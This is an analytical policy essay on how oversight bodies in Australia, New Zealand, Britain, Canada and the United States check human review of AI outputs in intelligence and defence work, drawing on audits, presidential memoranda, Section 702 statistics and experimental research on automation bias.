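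The review is also dated. In its corporate plan the following year, the Inspector-General's office (IGIS, 2025) noted that the agencies' work reflected the increasing use of AI. Parliament has since voted to extend the office's full oversight to ten agencies, four of which Jessup's inquiry did not cover. The AI tools agencies could buy in April 2024 are now long out of date.

### An impression from New Zealand

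Horsley, the New Zealand Inspector-General, divided his review into two parts. *Artificial intelligence frameworks and regulation* (Horsley, 2024), the first part, covers the rules on AI in New Zealand and abroad, how intelligence agencies might use the technology, and what would make it hard to oversee. The second examined what the country's two agencies, the NZSIS and the GCSB, were doing with AI. That report is classified, but Horsley published a three-page summary in June 2026.

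Horsley says the classified report covers how the agencies assess, approve and deploy AI systems, what kinds of systems they have, and how they check their own compliance. So his review was probably deeper than the Australian one, although the public summary is shorter.

Horsley found that the agencies had approached AI cautiously. He also found that neither relied on AI outputs for decisions, but his public summary gives no evidence for this. It would be hard to prove, because examining the AI tools would not show which decisions their outputs had influenced. An inspector would have to take a sample of decisions and work backwards from each one. In the case of the mistranslated voice message, that would mean going from a warrant application to an analyst's report and then to the translation, which might not be labelled as machine-made in either document. Horsley may have traced decisions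 this way, or he may have relied on the agencies' descriptions of their systems.

His summary contains two statements about human review. He writes that the agencies' policies, procedures and guidance cover "human review and validation", along with record-keeping, risk assessment and training, which is evidence that a policy exists. He also gives his impression that "there is an understanding within both agencies" that a human needs to verify machine outputs and consider matters such as their accuracy and reliability.

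Horsley had the impression that staff understood the need for checking, which is weaker evidence than seeing them do it. He was careful to call it an impression, which lets readers judge how much weight to give it. Jessup wrote that a commitment "ensures" human judgement, probably on no better evidence.

Horsley was more critical of the documentation, some of which was weak, especially in explaining risks. The agencies told him that "some gaps" were being fixed. Their expert advisory group was due to develop a risk framework specifically for AI but had not produced one when he wrote the summary, so the agencies were evidently using AI before they had agreed on a specific way to rank its risks. He wants the group to work out which uses of AI might approach or exceed the level of risk the agencies will accept, and he plans to review the framework with this in mind.

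A policy can exist but be too out of date to be useful. New Zealand's IGIS, Horsley's office, reported for 2024–25 that neither agency kept its policies sufficiently up to date, although many safeguards depend on them. The criticism was about policies in general, but AI tools change faster than most things an agency has policies about. For example, an instruction to check a translation in last year's software may not make much sense in this year's.

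### Britain and Canada

British commissioners have so far published more about what they intend to look for than about what they have found. The technology chapter of IPCO's report for 2024 has four paragraphs on overseeing AI. They mostly summarise the Scope of Interest in AI, a framework that "now informs our inspection programme", and add that IPCO was talking to public authorities about how they use AI in practice. The chapter does not report whether anyone at MI5, MI6 or GCHQ checks AI outputs properly.

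IPCO was in a good position to make one, because members of its Technology Advisory Panel joined inspections at all three agencies that year and the panel helped draft the framework. But the framework was still new, and IPCO described it in its list of the year's key issues as a way "to identify cases which fall within our oversight". It was reasonable to start there, since inspectors have to find the AI systems before they can examine the people who check them.

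Elsewhere in the same report, IPCO published more specific findings on subjects at least as sensitive. It examined how officials applied the government's rules on interviewing detainees held overseas and sharing intelligence about them. It found a high level of compliance and four cases where officials had misapplied the rules, all of which it considered minor. This finding describes what people did in particular cases, and publishing the number of errors evidently didn't endanger an operation. IPCO could report on human review of AI in the same way, for instance by stating how many of the AI-assisted cases it inspected had no sign of a human check.

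IPCO promised further updates on AI in its report for 2025, which it published on 29 October 2026. The part most relevant to human review describes an intelligence failure at GCHQ. As Martin reported, GCHQ had a method for "target discovery", or finding previously unknown people who may be of intelligence interest. The method was unreliable for users of one internet application, which worked in an unusual way that GCHQ did not know about. In a small number of cases, GCHQ linked innocent people to terrorism. This led to five stops at ports or airports under counter-terrorism powers. Officers detained people, downloaded the contents of their devices and took their biometrics.

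Martin's account does not link the method to AI. IPCO wrote that intelligence "can sometimes simply be wrong" and concluded that GCHQ could not have foreseen the problem and had acted to limit the effects as soon as it found out.

Still, a faulty AI flag could cause harm in much the same way. A technical method picks out a person, the result looks sound, and officials who know nothing about the method act on it. Someone at GCHQ presumably looked at these leads before passing them on. Even if they checked a lead against the underlying data, the link to a suspect would have looked real, because the data was misleading. An inspector who later read the file would have seen a lead, a check and an approval, all apparently in order.

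Only a comparison with the truth could have exposed the error. A test with known answers would have done so only if it had included users of that application, and nobody knew they were a special case. So measuring reviewers is the strongest of the four kinds of evidence, but it won't reveal a type of mistake that nobody has thought of.

Canada's review body, NSIRA, told ministers on 27 October 2025 that it was starting a study of how the security agencies define, use and oversee AI. Canadian law gives NSIRA access to everything the agencies hold, including classified material, except Cabinet confidences, so it can ask for logs and case files as well as policies. Whether it asks for them will matter more than the study's formal scope, because a study of how agencies "oversee" AI could easily examine only manuals and organisation charts.

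Knowing how agencies define AI could be useful. If one Canadian agency counts the ranking of messages as AI and another regards it as ordinary search software, their assurances about human review will not mean the same thing.

The other Canadian overseer, the Office of the Intelligence Commissioner, submitted its report for 2025 to the Prime Minister on 31 March 2026. The office is less likely to settle the question because the commissioner rules on broad programmes, most of which have not yet produced the outputs an analyst would check.

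### The statements sorted by evidence

The table gives the main public statements and the strongest evidence that each commissioner offered in public.

| Statement | Commissioner | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Some agencies have ethical frameworks and AI ethics boards | Jessup | A policy exists |
| AI adds to human judgement and does not replace it | Jessup | Staff say so, in written answers |
| Agencies check training data for bias | Jessup | Possibly files, which he does not describe |
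| Policies cover human review and validation | Horsley | A policy exists |
| Neither agency relied on AI outputs for decisions | Horsley | Unclear from the public summary |
| Staff understand that a human must verify outputs | Horsley | His impression, so at most what staff say |
| The agencies are filling gaps in their documentation | Horsley | Staff say so |
| Inspections now cover AI | IPCO | IPCO's description of its own work |

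None of these statements is based on a test of reviewers. Only the statement about training data, which is not about reviewers, clearly goes beyond policies and assurances.

The central reassurance in both the Australian and New Zealand reviews is that AI helps people and does not decide for them. This matters because a system that acted by itself would raise different and probably worse problems. But the reassurance is only about who makes the decision, and it would be equally true whether an agency's analysts caught most of the errors or none of them.

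### How much a light review can support

The commissioners deserve some leniency. They were reviewing a new technology that agencies had only begun to use, and they had small offices and many other duties. A full investigation of every translation tool would have taken inspectors away from overseeing informants, hacking and interception, where a mistake can cause immediate harm. Jessup urged the agencies to tighten their governance as AI moved into "higher risk or more operationally sensitive areas", which suggests that he thought his review suited the uses he saw in 2024 and was not a permanent clearance.

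The lower the risk really was, the more it excuses a light review. Drafting an internal memo with a chatbot is low-risk by most standards. Translation and triage, which both appear in these reviews, are harder to dismiss as low-risk. Jessup credited AI translation with "quicker, more informed decisions", but a decision that relies on a bad translation is quicker without being better informed. Horsley described triage as preparation for further human analysis, but that description fits only the material the software selects.

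The commissioners may also have seen much more than they could publish. This defence is strongest in New Zealand, where a classified report exists and Horsley has described its contents. It is weaker in Australia. According to the IGIS website, the office publishes full inquiry reports when it can, but usually has to put unclassified summaries in its annual report instead. The website lists the AI inquiry directly below that explanation. Jessup's document is presented as a final report and has no reference to a longer version, so it may be everything his office wrote on the subject apart from its correspondence with the agencies.

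In previous years, Leveson had written separately to Britain's Prime Minister about matters too sensitive to publish. He did not do so for 2024, because he had been able "to cover all matters in this report". The annual report therefore has no confidential supplement that might contain more detail about AI, though IPCO's reports on individual inspections may contain some.

Jessup's office could have asked each of the six agencies for 30 cases in which a machine translation had ended up in an intelligence report, and looked up whether anyone had opened the original first. At 15 minutes a case, the 180 cases would have taken one person 45 hours, or a little over a week. If analysts at one agency failed to open the original a tenth of the time, there would be only about a 4% chance (0.9^30) of finding no failures in its 30 cases. A sample with no failures would therefore have been decent evidence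 that analysts there rarely skipped this step.

This would not have shown how many mistranslations the analysts caught. It might also have been impossible, because the agencies may not have kept the logs or been able to find the right cases. But Jessup could have published that too. A finding such as "two of the six agencies cannot tell whether anyone checked" would have been more useful to the public than another statement that human judgement is important.

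Horsley may be best placed to get this kind of evidence. Since finishing his classified report, he has been discussing with the agencies how they will support his continuing oversight of AI. He sees a chance to build in "protocols and procedures supporting independent oversight" while the agencies are still at an early stage with the technology, and calls this critical. He could ask that every new tool record which outputs a person opened, what that person changed and how long it took. An agency can specify such a log fairly cheaply when it buys a tool. If it waits a few years, it won't be able to recover what its reviewers did in the meantime.

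## How the United States reports on AI in intelligence and defence

In the United States, several institutions divide the work that Horsley does in New Zealand. Each sees a different part of an agency's conduct and reports to different people, so an agency could describe its AI tools in detail to two or three of them without the public learning about those tools.

| Who | What they examine | Who receives the results | What the public gets |
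|---|---|---|---|
| Agency lawyers, privacy officers and AI chiefs | Compliance with law and the agency's own rules | The agency head and, on surveillance, the Justice Department, the court and Congress | Some policies, and yearly surveillance statistics |
| Inspectors general | Waste, abuse and how well programmes work | The agency head and Congress | Some reports, often with redactions |
| Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court | Whether surveillance programmes and their procedures are lawful | The government, and Congress for significant opinions | Some opinions, with redactions |
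| Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board | Whether counter-terrorism programmes protect privacy and liberties | The president, agencies and Congress | Unclassified reports |
| Congressional committees | Almost anything, including budgets | Congress | A few open hearings, and the laws they write |
| Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor | Whether programmes meet their goals | Congress | Most reports in full |

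The congressional committees can ask for nearly anything, but their members can rarely repeat what they learn. GAO publishes far more, though intelligence agencies have often resisted its audits. Inspectors general fall somewhere in between. The Pentagon inspector general's *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024), published with redactions, found that the department's central AI office was late in producing an AI policy and a plan to carry it out. That finding is useful to the public and seems hard for an adversary to use. But it concerns policy documents, and none of these bodies has the specific job of testing whether people catch AI errors.

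### The 2024 framework

In October 2024, the Biden administration tried to set common rules by issuing a memorandum on AI, known as NSM-25, together with the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024). The framework covered AI in national security systems, the government computer systems that agencies use for intelligence, military and similar work. FedScoop reported that agencies also had to have a chief AI officer and an AI governance board.

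Agencies could not use AI to take humans out of the loop for actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. They could not use AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and oversight by trained staff. They also could not circulate intelligence analysis based solely on AI outputs without warning the reader.

Other uses were permissible but "high-impact". An AI use fell into this category if its output was a principal basis for a decision that could create significant risks to national security, human rights, privacy or safety, among other things. The White House presumed that the category included:

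- tracking people in real time from biometrics alone, for military or police action
- classifying someone as a suspected terrorist or other threat, where this could affect their liberty, job or right to enter the country
- using AI as the sole means of producing finished intelligence analysis

Agencies had 180 days, until April 2025, to adopt minimum practices for high-impact AI. Before using a system, they had to assess its risks, test it in a realistic setting and, where practicable, have someone outside the development team evaluate it. They had to train operators on the particular tool and its likely failures, and assess those operators. They also had to ensure "appropriate human consideration and/or oversight" of decisions based on AI, and develop processes, including training, to prevent over-reliance on it, such as automation bias.

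The US minimum practices went further than the UK law on intelligence data, under which the only test is whether someone had an opportunity to intervene. They also addressed automation bias, because a person can be present and still decide badly. But an agency can train its staff against this bias without finding out whether the training worked, and the practices did not include counting how many wrong outputs the operators caught.

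If an American analyst had received the mistranslated voice message from the invented case, the rule about warning readers would not have applied to her report, because she wrote it herself and had other grounds for suspicion. Whether the translation tool counted as high-impact would have depended on how her report was used. If the report helped to put the speaker on a terrorist watchlist, the tool arguably influenced the outcome significantly, and all the minimum practices would then have applied. If the report only led a colleague to read more messages, the tool probably would not have counted as high-impact. An agency would have had to decide this before using the tool, when it could only guess how the translations would be used.

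The framework also required agencies to keep inventories of high-impact AI and to report annually. Department heads who added to the categories of prohibited or high-impact AI had to publish the additions in an unclassified list, with classified annexes where necessary. Outsiders could therefore learn from these lists which kinds of AI a department considered risky, but not how any particular system performed. Most civilian agencies must compile inventories of their individual AI uses, but the Defense Department is exempt, as GAO noted in a review of generative AI.

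### What replaced it

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which "rescinds and replaces" NSM-25 "and associated guidance". This also rescinded the 2024 framework, because it existed to carry out part of NSM-25. The framework's high-impact list, its duties on human oversight and automation bias, and its requirements for inventories and annual reports no longer bind agencies as White House policy. Agencies may still have internal rules that they wrote to comply with the framework, but they must bring these into line with the new policy.

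That new policy mostly requires officials to write documents. The Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body, and the White House budget office had until 3 September to issue rules governing AI in national security systems, including reporting requirements. A classified annex was due the same day. Officials then had until 3 October to produce standard methods for testing AI, a joint strategy on its risks, and a training curriculum that covers its limitations. It isn't clear whether they met these deadlines.

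The governance rules matter most for human review. NSPM-11 calls for them to match the rules for civilian federal systems as closely as is appropriate, and the civilian rules require human oversight of high-impact AI. Officials could therefore restore much of the 2024 framework by copying from the civilian rules, or they could decide that little in those rules is appropriate for intelligence work.

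NSPM-11 uses the phrase "human oversight" once, in a passage criticizing America's competitors for using AI with little regard for it. It does not mention automation bias, but it does require AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as being able to monitor what a system does and correct it when needed.

The government says that earlier administrations imposed "undue bureaucracy" and that the military and intelligence agencies can adopt AI faster while "maintaining rigorous oversight". Commanders and agency heads remain accountable for respecting civil liberties. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents the memorandum as a way to get better AI to soldiers and intelligence staff while ensuring that they use it responsibly.

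Outsiders have read the memorandum in opposite ways. EPIC, a privacy group, called its language on rights "lip service" in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, saw the memorandum and an executive order from the same week as signs of "a more cautious, custodial stance". They seem to use different baselines. EPIC was worried about losing guardrails, while Klare compared the directives with the free hand the administration had first given technology companies.

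EPIC has the stronger argument on human review, at least until the replacement rules are public. Holding a commander accountable establishes who answers for a bad decision once it is discovered, but an agency still needs a way to discover that an AI output was wrong. That need is growing because the NSA is setting up an AI centre and the CIA has reorganised its technology offices, according to *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* (Collins, 2026). CIA director John Ratcliffe promised to "take smart risks", experiment and then correct course.

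The 2024 framework left autonomous weapons to a separate rule, Defense Department Directive 3000.09. NSPM-11 keeps that directive but ordered the department to update it by 3 September and review it every year (Constantin, 2026, *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands*). The January 2023 version requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander may exercise that judgement in advance, by deciding where, when and against what kind of target to use the weapon, so a person need not approve each strike. Senior officials must also review many such weapons before development and again before the military fields them. The Pentagon left "appropriate" flexible because a missile defence system and a hunting drone call for different levels of judgement, but this also gives an auditor little to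 measure against.

### What the Section 702 statistics count

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act allows agencies to obtain foreigners' calls, emails and other messages from American communications companies without a warrant for each target, as long as the foreigners are believed to be abroad. When these foreigners communicate with Americans, the agencies collect the Americans' messages too, and staff can search for those without a warrant. Civil liberties groups have objected to these searches for years.

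Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) lapsed on 12 June 2026. This was the first time Congress had let it expire, and it followed a failed House vote, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *Surveillance authority nears historic lapse as House deadlock meets intelligence leadership fight*. Collection continues because the surveillance court approved a one-year certification in March, and the law lets agencies keep collecting until that certification runs out, as *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) explains.

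In November the Director of National Intelligence, the Attorney General and the CIA director asked Congress to restore the law. Advocacy groups want Congress to require a warrant before anyone searches for Americans' data, and they oppose attaching the renewal to the annual defence bill. As of 18 November, Congress had not decided whether to attach it. The government mainly argues that the programme is valuable. It attributes more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing at least partly to Section 702, according to NPR's *A key US spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (2026).

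The court approves the procedures for choosing targets, searching the data and protecting Americans' information, but not individual searches. Officials from the Justice Department and the intelligence director's office check samples of the agencies' work afterwards and report violations to the court and Congress. An agency that adopted an AI search tool might have to tell the court if the tool changed or violated the agency's procedures. If the agency believed the tool fitted the existing procedures, the judges might hear little about it.

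The Office of the Director of National Intelligence publishes an annual statistical report. It gives the number of court orders under Section 702, an estimate of the number of foreign targets, and figures for searches of the data that use terms associated with US persons, a legal category that includes citizens and permanent residents. It also gives figures for intelligence reports that contain US persons' identities. For NSA and CIA searches of message content, the report counts distinct terms, so software that searched for one US person's email address 400 times would add one to the total.

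The assumption behind these statistics is that someone enters a term associated with a known American to retrieve raw messages. Some AI tools fit this assumption better than others.

| Use of an AI tool | Would it add to the count of searches for Americans? |
|---|---|
| An analyst enters an American's email address and the tool retrieves raw messages | Yes |
| She asks the tool to summarise the messages it has just retrieved | No, because a summary is not another retrieval |
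| She asks which of a foreign target's contacts are arranging shipments, and the answer is mostly about an American | Probably not, because she entered no term for an American |
| The tool then searches for that American's other email addresses by itself | It should, if the agency logs the tool's own searches |
| A model ranks all of the day's new messages by likely interest | Probably not |
| She names the American in a report and sends it to other agencies | No, but the report may appear in the separate figures on identities |

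An agency could adopt stricter counting rules than these, and the answers marked "probably" depend on how its lawyers read the definition of a search. But the distortion could be large. For example, an agency's staff might search for 1,000 Americans by name in one year. The next year they might search for 500 by name and otherwise ask a model open questions about foreign targets, and the model's answers might discuss another 800 Americans. The published count would fall by half, and a member of Congress reading the report would reasonably think that privacy had improved, even though the number of Americans whose messages the staff had learned about had risen from 1,000 to 1,300.

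In *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* (2026), the civil liberties lawyer Faiza Patel argued that using language models for this surveillance erodes the rules that protect Americans. The FBI's rules show one way this could happen. Since 2024, FBI staff have generally needed approval from a supervisor or lawyer before searching Section 702 data for an American, and they must record a reason. These requirements apply when someone decides to search for a particular American. If an agent instead asks a model an open question, the answer may include information about an American without anyone having had to explain in advance why the FBI wanted it.

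AI summaries are also difficult to oversee because a model can assemble a person's travel, friendships and money troubles from 50 messages that each seemed trivial. The statistics on searches don't distinguish this from someone reading a single intercepted email, and a rule about who may open a message does little to limit what software infers from many messages together.

An agency could avoid these problems by programming its tools to log every retrieval, withhold answers about Americans until a supervisor approves them, and count the Americans who appear. Analysts might also read fewer irrelevant private messages. Patel's argument is therefore strongest when an agency adds a language model without changing procedures that lawyers wrote for people typing in names.

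NSPM-11 requires that AI use respect the Constitution and privacy law, and it bars agencies from using AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance". These requirements prohibit what was already illegal, but they leave open what an agency should do when a new kind of search is lawful only because nobody had thought of it when the rules were written.

### The oversight board's ability to act

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board would be the obvious body to review the use of AI in intelligence and defence. Its members can see classified files, and they publish what they can. The board's 2023 report on Section 702 gave the public an unusually detailed account of how the programme worked.

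The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board has five seats and needs three members for a quorum. President Trump fired two members without cause in January 2025. Another member also departed and one seat was already vacant, so the board was left with one member. Without a quorum, it can continue some staff work, but it cannot open a major inquiry or adopt a report with the authority of the full board. Litigation over the firings was unresolved in November, when James (2026), in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*, urged the judges to defend the board's independence.

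So its ability to act is fragile at best. New appointments could restore the quorum, but members who believe the president can dismiss them at will may hesitate to publish unwelcome findings about a surveillance programme that the president wants Congress to renew.

The intelligence director's office, which publishes the Section 702 statistics, has also been under strain. It went through repeated staff cuts under Bill Pulte, who was briefly acting director before the Senate confirmed Jay Clayton in July, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Senate confirms Clayton as Trump’s next intelligence director*. The cuts may not have affected the people who compile the statistics, but redesigning the report to cover AI searches would take staff time.

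### GAO and the Pentagon's responsible AI office

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, is the most informative recent audit in this area. It examines Responsible AI, the Pentagon's term for its approach to making AI systems safe and trustworthy. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) sets the department's Responsible AI policy, and the military services and defence agencies carry it out.

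The CDAO's Responsible AI Division had authority to employ ten people, including an AI ethicist. By February 2026 it had filled three of those posts (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*). That month, officials counted 378 uses of AI across the department. According to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026), they thought the true number was probably higher. The services and agencies are responsible for inspecting the systems, while the division was supposed to provide the guidance and tools.

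A council that coordinates the work also did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed other priorities, including work on a toolkit for generative AI. Staff at four parts of the department told GAO they ran into problems during the gap that "would have benefited from collaboration". The council then resumed meeting but still had no charter setting out who does what or how often it should meet. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) reports that 29 of the 64 tasks (45%) in the department's 2022 plan for Responsible AI were incomplete in April 2026.

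GAO also surveyed ten parts of the department, including the Defense Intelligence Agency and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, about one AI use each. Seven said they would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment, and three didn't know. Six had identified operational risks and four had not. Four said no requirements for their system matched the department's principles for Responsible AI. The Marine Corps reported that the department's Responsible AI tools were unavailable on classified systems, which is a serious limitation for intelligence work. The Air Force complained that suppliers of proprietary models did not reveal enough about their data and algorithms.

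These findings are mostly answers to a questionnaire from the summer of 2025, covering about ten of at least 378 AI uses. GAO warned against generalising from them. They also cover how systems are monitored, not how well people review the outputs. But GAO published how many respondents gave each answer, including "don't know", which is more informative than the commissioners' general assurances in Australia and New Zealand.

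GAO recommended that the CDAO give the council a charter and deal with the division's staffing needs. The Pentagon agreed to both in an email. But CDAO officials had told GAO that they were "unlikely to fill vacant positions or increase staffing" during a restructuring, so the division may not get new staff soon. GAO set no completion date, and both recommendations remained open in late October.

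The Pentagon has a mixed record of acting on earlier advice. GAO (2023) found that it could not fully identify who belonged to its AI workforce, and recommended that it set a timeline for doing so. GAO's earlier recommendations on the AI workforce and collaboration were still open in May 2026, and GAO has now suggested that Congress consider ordering the Pentagon to carry them out. GAO cannot compel agencies to act. The White House budget director, Russ Vought, stressed this in a March memo that described GAO's views as "not binding", according to Military Times' *Pentagon failed to assess impact of cuts to civilian workforce, watchdog finds*.

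The Pentagon's priorities have also changed. Its January 2026 strategy calls for an "AI first" force and, as part of Responsible AI, requires the department to use models without supplier restrictions that might limit lawful military uses. Since August 2025, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) has reported to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, instead of the deputy secretary of defense. Michael wants the department to adopt AI quickly.

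Michael is also using AI to write the reports that Congress requires. GAO counted about 1,400 of these in 2020, up from 500 in 2000. Fortune (2026) quoted Michael describing a yearly report that would take 200 hours of staff time without AI and can be finished in five with its help. Even if staff spent all five hours checking the draft, they would have one hour for every 40 previously spent on research and writing. A committee that received such a report would be depending on human review of an AI output, probably without knowing how careful that review was.

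## Why a human reviewer can fail to catch AI errors

Psychologists have spent decades studying how people use advice from machines, and their research offers some evidence on whether an official with five hours can find the mistakes in a report that used to take 200 hours. Experimenters know which outputs are wrong, so they can count how often people accept them. The commissioners in Australia and New Zealand published no such count. But most people in these experiments are students, soldiers, doctors or members of the public, and few are intelligence analysts, so the results are better evidence of how review fails than of how often it fails inside an agency.

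### Earlier experiments

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and the United Kingdom. Participants had to identify whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds, they did ten timed rounds, with 7 or 10 seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft. They gave an answer, usually received a recommendation from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", and could then change their answer. The researchers randomised whether the recommendation was right and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in training.

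People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an AI, the estimated chance of switching was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with a modest amount, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think a little knowledge makes people overconfident about what AI can do. Switching is only a rough measure of automation bias, because someone who switches to the right answer has used the advice well.

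Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 to test whether people and AI do better together than apart. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

Results varied widely around that average. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both, but when the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own. In one set of experiments that the researchers describe, an AI was right 73% of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds. On the hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI's help, so adding a person to the AI raised errors from 27 per 100 to 31. On the birds,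 people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with help, so adding a person to the AI cut errors from 27 per 100 to 10. The researchers suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

This is awkward for machine translation, since an agency's reviewers may be weakest in the languages for which it most needs the software.

### Cadets and soldiers

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the aircraft task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025 (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where people could find the right answer by looking carefully at the aircraft, the cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of trials and the survey respondents in 9.0%.

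Those percentages understate the problem because their denominators include trials in which the AI was right. In trials where the AI was wrong, the chance of following its advice was 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for practice scores and other differences. The cadets switched more often when they heard that the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5% of trials) than when they heard that it was still in training (4.6%). Whether the adviser was a human or an AI made little difference.

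Kahn and colleagues think military education may explain the difference, but they can't prove it. The cadets were already much better at the task, scoring 77% during practice compared with the public's 52%. The public did about as well as they would have by guessing, so they had good reason to take advice.

The researchers also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, which they call algorithm aversion, or undue distrust of a machine. This figure is harder to interpret because it seems to include many cadets who already had the right answer and no reason to switch. It covers 516 cadet trials, close to the roughly 524 easy rounds in which 236 cadets would have had AI advice of any kind (236 × 5 × 4/9).

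Stronger evidence of aversion comes from Israel. Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a replica of an AI targeting system for *Black Box Warfare* (2026). According to the paper's abstract, which Schneier (2026) reproduces in *AI for Military Support*, they ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants were more willing to approve a strike based on information from human intelligence officers than from the system, especially if the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. More detailed information eliminated this difference. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) writes that the team found no evidence of automation bias, but cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

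The result challenges the assumption that soldiers simply approve whatever a machine recommends, but reluctance to approve strikes doesn't show that they can spot the wrong ones. A soldier who rejected a fifth of the system's recommendations at random would look averse to AI but would catch errors only by luck. The participants were also answering a survey, without a backlog of targets or a commander waiting for the next one.

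### Fluent text and convincing sources

An aircraft's outline is either visible or hidden, but a machine translation can read confidently even when it is wrong. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), published in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, warns that AI-generated assessments "sound authoritative" and that analysts may give them too much weight.

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) tested how people treat a chatbot's answers. They gave 1,372 people reasoning puzzles across three experiments. Most could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly set to be right on some questions and wrong on others. Compared with having no chatbot, accuracy in the first experiment was 25 percentage points higher when the chatbot was right and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Using the chatbot also made people more confident, even after errors.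 That matters in an agency because a confident analyst is less likely to ask a linguist for help.

Experts can also be misled by AI errors. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6% with a language model's help. They resisted its wrong recommendations 92% of the time when none of the cited sources seemed to them to support the recommendation, but only 35% of the time when at least one did. Citations also made them much more likely to accept correct advice (77% against 34%), so removing citations would be a mistake. But an intelligence summary that cites a genuine report could mislead an analyst in the same way if it slightly overstates the report's findings.

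*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older experiment with 27 radiologists, which had the steepest fall in accuracy. They rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. On those 12, the least experienced readers' accuracy fell from about 80% to 20%, and the most experienced readers' from 82% to 46%. Real systems may make errors less often, and the radiologists had been set up to trust this one, but even the most experienced readers were wrong on over half of the mammograms with wrong suggestions.

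The problem persists with newer AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated their earlier review for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. Across 420 papers, people with AI again did better than people alone. In the minority of results that also covered AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever was better, the people or the AI alone. The researchers audited only 30 papers at each stage of the automated work, so some errors may remain. They also accepted only peer-reviewed papers, so many of the models were probably older than those agencies can buy today.

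People don't defer to AI this way in every setting. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial of a chatbot that prepared patients' cases for specialists. A classifier could hardly distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who didn't, which suggests that the doctors weren't copying its text. The doctors could question their patients directly, while an analyst reviewing a translated phone call usually can't question the speakers.

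### Time pressure

Experiments don't clearly show that people accept more AI errors when they have less time. In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, half of the 485 participants had 30 seconds per puzzle. According to PsyPost, the limit lowered overall accuracy, but people relied heavily on the chatbot with or without the limit. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated how much of a tissue sample was tumour, first alone and then with AI advice. In 38 of 560 assessments (about 7%), wrong advice led them to abandon a correct judgement about whether the amount was above or below a threshold. Time pressure didn't change how often this happened, but the resulting estimates were further off under time pressure.

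In these tasks, everything the person needed was on the screen. An analyst may instead have to find a recording, play it twice and ask a colleague about a dialect, which she can't do in 20 seconds however vigilant she is. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to automation more as its output becomes harder to verify. So a deadline probably does the most harm in intelligence work when checking the output requires information that isn't on the screen.

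Armed forces buy AI partly for its speed. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) quotes US admiral Brad Cooper, who wrote in March that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot" and that AI can turn processes that take hours or days into ones that take seconds. Both statements could be true of a system whose users have no time to check its output.

### Rare errors

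An AI system that is nearly always right can make its reviewers worse at catching its errors. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with ones whose accuracy varied. An analyst who has checked 200 translations and found them all good can reasonably conclude that checking is usually a waste of time.

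People are also bad at finding rare things in general. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), people sorting cases missed a larger share of the targets when targets were rarer. In one condition with 10% targets, they missed more than half of them. Looking for a few bad translations among many good ones is a similar task, although the people in the study were not reviewing AI outputs.

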